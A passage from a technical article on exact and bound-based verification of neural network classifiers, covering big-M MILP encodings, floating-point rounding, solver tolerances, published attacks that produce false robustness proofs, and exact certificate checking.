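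Verification time at the training radius is therefore a poor guide to the time at a slightly larger radius. A designer who needs proofs at ε = 0.1 could train at ε = 0.12, giving up some accuracy for a margin.

### Does easy verification of trained networks count?

Sceptics can object that interval bounds are enough only for networks adapted to suit them, and that these networks are less accurate. A fast proof for such a network would then be little evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

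The evidence supports much of this. On Zhao and colleagues' competition classifiers, interval arithmetic left most neurons unsettled. Tjeng and colleagues computed the smallest change that fools small digit classifiers trained without regard to robustness. The best guarantee from the incomplete methods they compared, which included linear programming bounds, was less than half that size, and the gap grew with depth. Reshaping a network can also make it less accurate. Two colour-photograph classifiers, trained to be provably robust at radii of 2/255 and 8/255, misclassified 39% and 73% of the unperturbed test images.

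But a designer who needs a guarantee can choose which network to deploy. The small convolutional digit classifier has two versions for ε = 0.1, one trained on attack images and one trained on a linear programming bound. The first misclassifies 0.96% of the test images and the second 1.89%. The exact verifier proved that the second classifies 95.62% of the images correctly throughout their boxes, but it could prove this for only 92.79% with the first within the time limit. The second is therefore more useful to someone who needs a proof, although the first may be more robust, since counterexamples turned up for only 4.21% of its images.

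The reply is convincing for small radii and simple images, where making a network easy to verify lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point. It is much weaker for colour photographs, and it fails if the network is already in use and cannot be changed. For those networks, linear bound propagation is the better default if a graphics processor is available, based on Zhao and colleagues' timings.

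## Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The big-M encoding is exact in exact arithmetic whenever the bounds are valid. However, verifiers compute the bounds in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results to a fixed number of digits, and MILP solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. Either the rounding or the solver's tolerance can lead to a wrong verdict.

### Bounds that round the wrong way

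A computer rounds the result of each addition or multiplication to a number it can store. In the standard model of this error, the relative error of each operation is at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, the format in which many networks run. *TAO* (2025) uses this model to check the outputs of neural networks.

Rounding errors can make a bound too tight. Suppose a neuron computes q = z1 + 0.004·z2 − 1, with z1 and z2 in [0, 1], so its true upper bound is 0.004. With three significant digits, 1 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 1 gives u = 0. The verifier then removes the neuron as always off, although it outputs 0.004 when both inputs are 1. A proof that depends on this output being 0 may be false.

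Rounding outward prevents this. The verifier rounds every intermediate result up when it computes an upper bound and down when it computes a lower bound. In the example, 1.004 becomes 1.01 and u becomes 0.01. This bound is looser than 0.004 but valid, so the neuron keeps its 0/1 variable.

A verifier can also widen the computed interval by a margin that covers the worst possible rounding error. For a weighted sum of n terms, the margin is about n times the relative error of one operation, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the margin is about 0.005 in single precision and 10⁻¹¹ in double precision. Interval arithmetic magnifies the margin from layer to layer like any other width. With the growth factor of 2.5 per layer from the earlier example, nine more layers turn 0.005 into about 18 and 10⁻¹¹ into about 4 × 10⁻⁸. In double precision,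 a verifier can therefore make interval bounds safe with almost no loss of tightness.

Most verifiers ignore rounding errors in their own computations, according to Jia and Rinard (2020) in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They name two incomplete verifiers by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues that do bound these errors. ReluVal aims for reliable bounds but computes the coefficients of its linear expressions in ordinary floating point, according to Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*.

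Margins sized for double-precision rounding cover the verifier's own errors, so the result holds for the network as a mathematical function. If the deployed network runs in single precision, its pre-activations can fall outside the verifier's bounds, and the verifier needs larger margins sized for single-precision rounding.

### A 0/1 variable that is only nearly 0

MILP solvers also work in floating point, so they accept values of a 0/1 variable that are only close to 0 or 1. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, in Gurobi's manual, gives the default tolerance as 10⁻⁵, so δ = 0.00001 counts as 0. With u = 2,000, the inequality z ≤ uδ then allows a neuron that should output 0 to output 0.02.

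The same happens when δ is close to 1. If the solver treats δ = 0.99999 as 1, the inequality z ≤ q − l(1 − δ) lets the output exceed q by up to |l|/100,000. In both cases the maximum error is the big-M constant times the tolerance, so a constant that is 100 times too large makes the maximum error 100 times too large.

| Big-M constant | Leak at the default tolerance, 10⁻⁵ | Leak at Gurobi's minimum, 10⁻⁹ |
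|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00013 | 0.000000013 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100,000 | 10 |

The first two constants are close to the average widths of the MILP and interval ranges on Zhao and colleagues' classifiers, and the third is the average interval width in the twenty-layer network described earlier. Leaks also add up across neurons. If 100 neurons each leak 0.02 and feed a neuron in the next layer through weights of 0.1, that neuron's pre-activation can be wrong by 0.2. Loose interval bounds therefore make a verifier less reliable as well as slower.

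Gurobi has a second tolerance, which lets a solution violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. Both tolerances are absolute, so they don't scale with the numbers in the program. The integrality tolerance causes the larger error when a big-M constant exceeds 0.1.

### False alarms and false proofs

A leak adds solutions to the program and removes none, so the reported maximum can be too high, and the solver can return a "counterexample" whose output the network does not produce. A verifier can catch this by running the reported input through the network. But if the leak keeps the solver's maximum above the threshold, the verifier has neither a proof nor a real counterexample.

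False proofs arise when the solver misses a real solution. According to the Gurobi manual, this can happen when a variable ranges over [−10¹⁰, 10¹⁰]. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ then requires a relative accuracy of 10⁻¹⁶, which is beyond double precision, so rounding may cause the solver to reject the true optimum as infeasible. The manual includes an example of bad scaling in a linear program with 975 constraints. Randomly rescaling the variables by factors of up to 10⁷ did not change the reported optimum, but the solver gave more and more warnings as the factors grew. At 10⁸, it stopped almost at once and reported that the model was "infeasible or unbounded".

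Many verifiers write the violation of the property as a constraint, so the property holds if no solution exists. If the solver wrongly reports that the program is infeasible, the verifier produces a false proof.

The programs that bound individual neurons carry the same risk. If a neuron's true maximum is 10⁻⁷ and the solver reports 0, a verifier with a threshold of zero wrongly treats the neuron as always off. Requiring a reported maximum below −10⁻⁵ makes this error less likely, though still possible, and adds a few 0/1 variables.

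### Wrong verdicts from exact verifiers

Two groups have obtained wrong verdicts from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. Zombori and colleagues showed that someone can design a network that the verifier accepts as robust when it is not. This happened with all three solvers they tried, Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, so switching between them does not prevent it. They also showed that a network can pass verification despite hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defends against their attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

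A proof from such a verifier is therefore not enough for a regulator or buyer to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

Jia and Rinard showed that a verifier can also be wrong about networks that are not malicious. They trained a digit classifier and a classifier of colour photographs to be robust, and took 32 images for each that the verifier had proved robust. They then looked for slightly darkened versions of these images that the verifier still accepted, but for which an allowed change altered the label when the network ran. They ran each network with five implementations of its convolutions, which gave 320 cases, and succeeded in 82 of them. Successes per implementation ranged from 8 to 32 of 64 cases, with the most for a fast algorithm that has larger rounding errors.

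This shows that the verdict depends on software details that the verifier does not model. It is not an error rate for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose brightness levels at which the network was only barely robust.

On the digit images, Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, which proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin for a fixed network, but Jia and Rinard could still get a false proof from CROWN when they could choose the weights.

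To compensate for numerical error, one could verify a slightly larger box than necessary (for example, ε = 0.1 when only 0.09999 is required). Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the extra width, and a supplier can scale the network's scores to enlarge the error.

### Reducing the leak

Tighter constants reduce the leak proportionally, and they are the only remedy here that also strengthens the relaxation. Proving a neuron stable removes its leak entirely. The drawback is the time spent computing bounds.

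A user can also lower the integrality tolerance. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* gives a minimum of 10⁻⁹ and warns that very tight values may significantly increase running time. Elsewhere, Gurobi says the benefit is often limited and recommends a separate setting, IntegralityFocus. CPLEX has the same default of 10⁻⁵ and accepts a tolerance of zero, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* notes that rounding can still leave small deviations.

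Rescaling a neuron's weights, as described earlier, shrinks its leak along with its constants, but the larger outgoing weights magnify the leak by the same factor, so its effect on the output doesn't change. Rescaling helps with ordinary rounding errors, which grow when a program mixes very large and very small coefficients. Gurobi recommends keeping all coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

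An indicator constraint avoids the big-M constant. It states that z = 0 if δ = 0, and the solver enforces this by branching. An SOS constraint also avoids the constant by requiring that at most one of several variables be nonzero, which suits Grimstad and Andersson's encoding of a pre-activation as a positive part minus a negative part. According to Gurobi, both may give more accurate solutions but often take more time. Without big-M rows, the relaxation also lacks the upper edge of the triangle unless the verifier or the solver adds it, which again requires valid bounds.

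### Solving in exact or outward-rounded arithmetic

Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so a verifier could in principle use exact fractions throughout. Jia and Rinard see three obstacles:

- Nobody has studied how fast exact MILP solvers would be on neural networks, and they are unlikely to be fast enough.
- The verifier must also compute the bounds exactly, and existing tools don't.
- The result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they know of provides.

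The second obstacle is the easiest to remove with interval arithmetic, which uses only sums and products. The fractions get longer with each layer, but the verifier can shorten them by rounding outward.

Jia and Rinard consider a conservative solver more practical. Both the solver and the code that builds the optimization program would round outward at every step. The guarantee would then cover floating-point networks too, but only for a stated implementation. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip could invalidate it.

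### Certificates that a separate program can check

A verifier does not have to rely on its solver being correct if the solver returns evidence for its answer. For a counterexample, the evidence is the input itself. For a proof, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree with the same structure as the search. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf holds a vector that proves its subproblem has no solution.

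Gokavarapu proposed in December 2025 to check every step of a verifier in exact arithmetic, including the bounds. The solver may work in floating point, but it exports its evidence as fractions for a small checker to verify. The checker works on the program's constraints, each written as a row that sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of variables.

To certify a bound, the solver supplies a non-negative multiplier for every row. The checker multiplies the rows by these numbers and adds them up. If the left side is exactly the bounded quantity and the right side is no larger than the claimed bound, the bound holds. In the small network, four rows with multiplier 1 prove that q1's neuron is off:

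- h1 − x1/2 − x2/2 ≤ 1
- h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1
- x1 ≤ 1
- q1 − h1 − h2 ≤ −3.5

The sum is q1 ≤ −0.5. The first two rows are the upper edges of the triangles for h1 and h2, and the last row defines q1.

To certify that a branch is empty, the multipliers must cancel every variable and leave a negative right side. For example, adding y ≤ 2 and −y ≤ −2.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible.

Gokavarapu's example of a stable neuron computes s = −2x − 1/5 with x in [0, 1]. Adding twice the row −x ≤ 0 to the row s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5, so the neuron is off and needs no 0/1 variable. The multipliers 2 and 1 certify the same bound that interval arithmetic gives. Every interval bound has such a certificate, with multiplier 1 for the row that defines the neuron and the absolute value of each weight for the row that sets the matching end of its input's range. A verifier can write these certificates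 down without calling a solver.

The big-M rows have no certificates of their own. The exactness theorem guarantees that they are valid if l and u are, so the evidence for them is the certificates for these two bounds. But Gokavarapu's checking algorithms take all rows as given, so they would not detect a mistake in constructing the program. A complete checker would also have to rebuild each big-M row from the weights and the certified bounds.

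If the rows have a solution, every linear inequality that follows from them has a certificate of this kind. Commercial solvers also routinely add cuts that are valid only because δ is 0 or 1, and these certificates do not cover such cuts. A verifier would have to switch them off or justify them another way.

The size of the proof could also be a problem. Gokavarapu proves that an empty branch of a program with d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. For Tjeng and colleagues' 500-ReLU network, with 784 pixels and about 300 unstable neurons of three variables each, d is about 1,700. The average search has 4,641 nodes, about 2,300 of them leaves, so the proof for one image could contain up to four million multipliers, each a fraction. Checking the proof should still take much less time than finding it, since *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*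 (2025) proves that checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

Gokavarapu works through examples with one or two ReLUs by hand but reports no implementation, running times or tests on a trained network.

An implementation would also have to repair the solver's multipliers, because after rounding they rarely cancel exactly. Interval bounds can do this. Suppose the solver returns 0.99 instead of 1 for the second row above. The first three rows then add up to

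h1 + 0.99·h2 + 0.005·x1 − 0.005·x2 ≤ 2.99

The difference between h1 + h2 and this left side is 0.01·h2 − 0.005·x1 + 0.005·x2. Since h2 is at most 2 and the inputs lie in [−1, 1], the difference is at most 0.03. So h1 + h2 ≤ 3.02 and q1 ≤ −0.48, which still proves that the neuron is off. The correction is proportional to the ranges of the variables, so loose bounds make it larger too.

Outside neural networks, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents checkers for the output of logic solvers, with a machine-checked proof that covers everything from reading the input file to the verdict. This provides the link between problem and rows that Gokavarapu's checkers lack. In an early version, however, the formal proof still passed after the developers deliberately swapped two exit commands, which made the checker print "verified" for every proof it rejected.

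A certificate in exact arithmetic still does not account for the rounding errors of the deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for methods that bound how fast a network's output can change. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact product of a weight and an activation is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If the implementation's total error is less than half that step product, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it, and the deployed network computes exactly what the verifier analysed. This requires training a network with coarser numbers, and researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.
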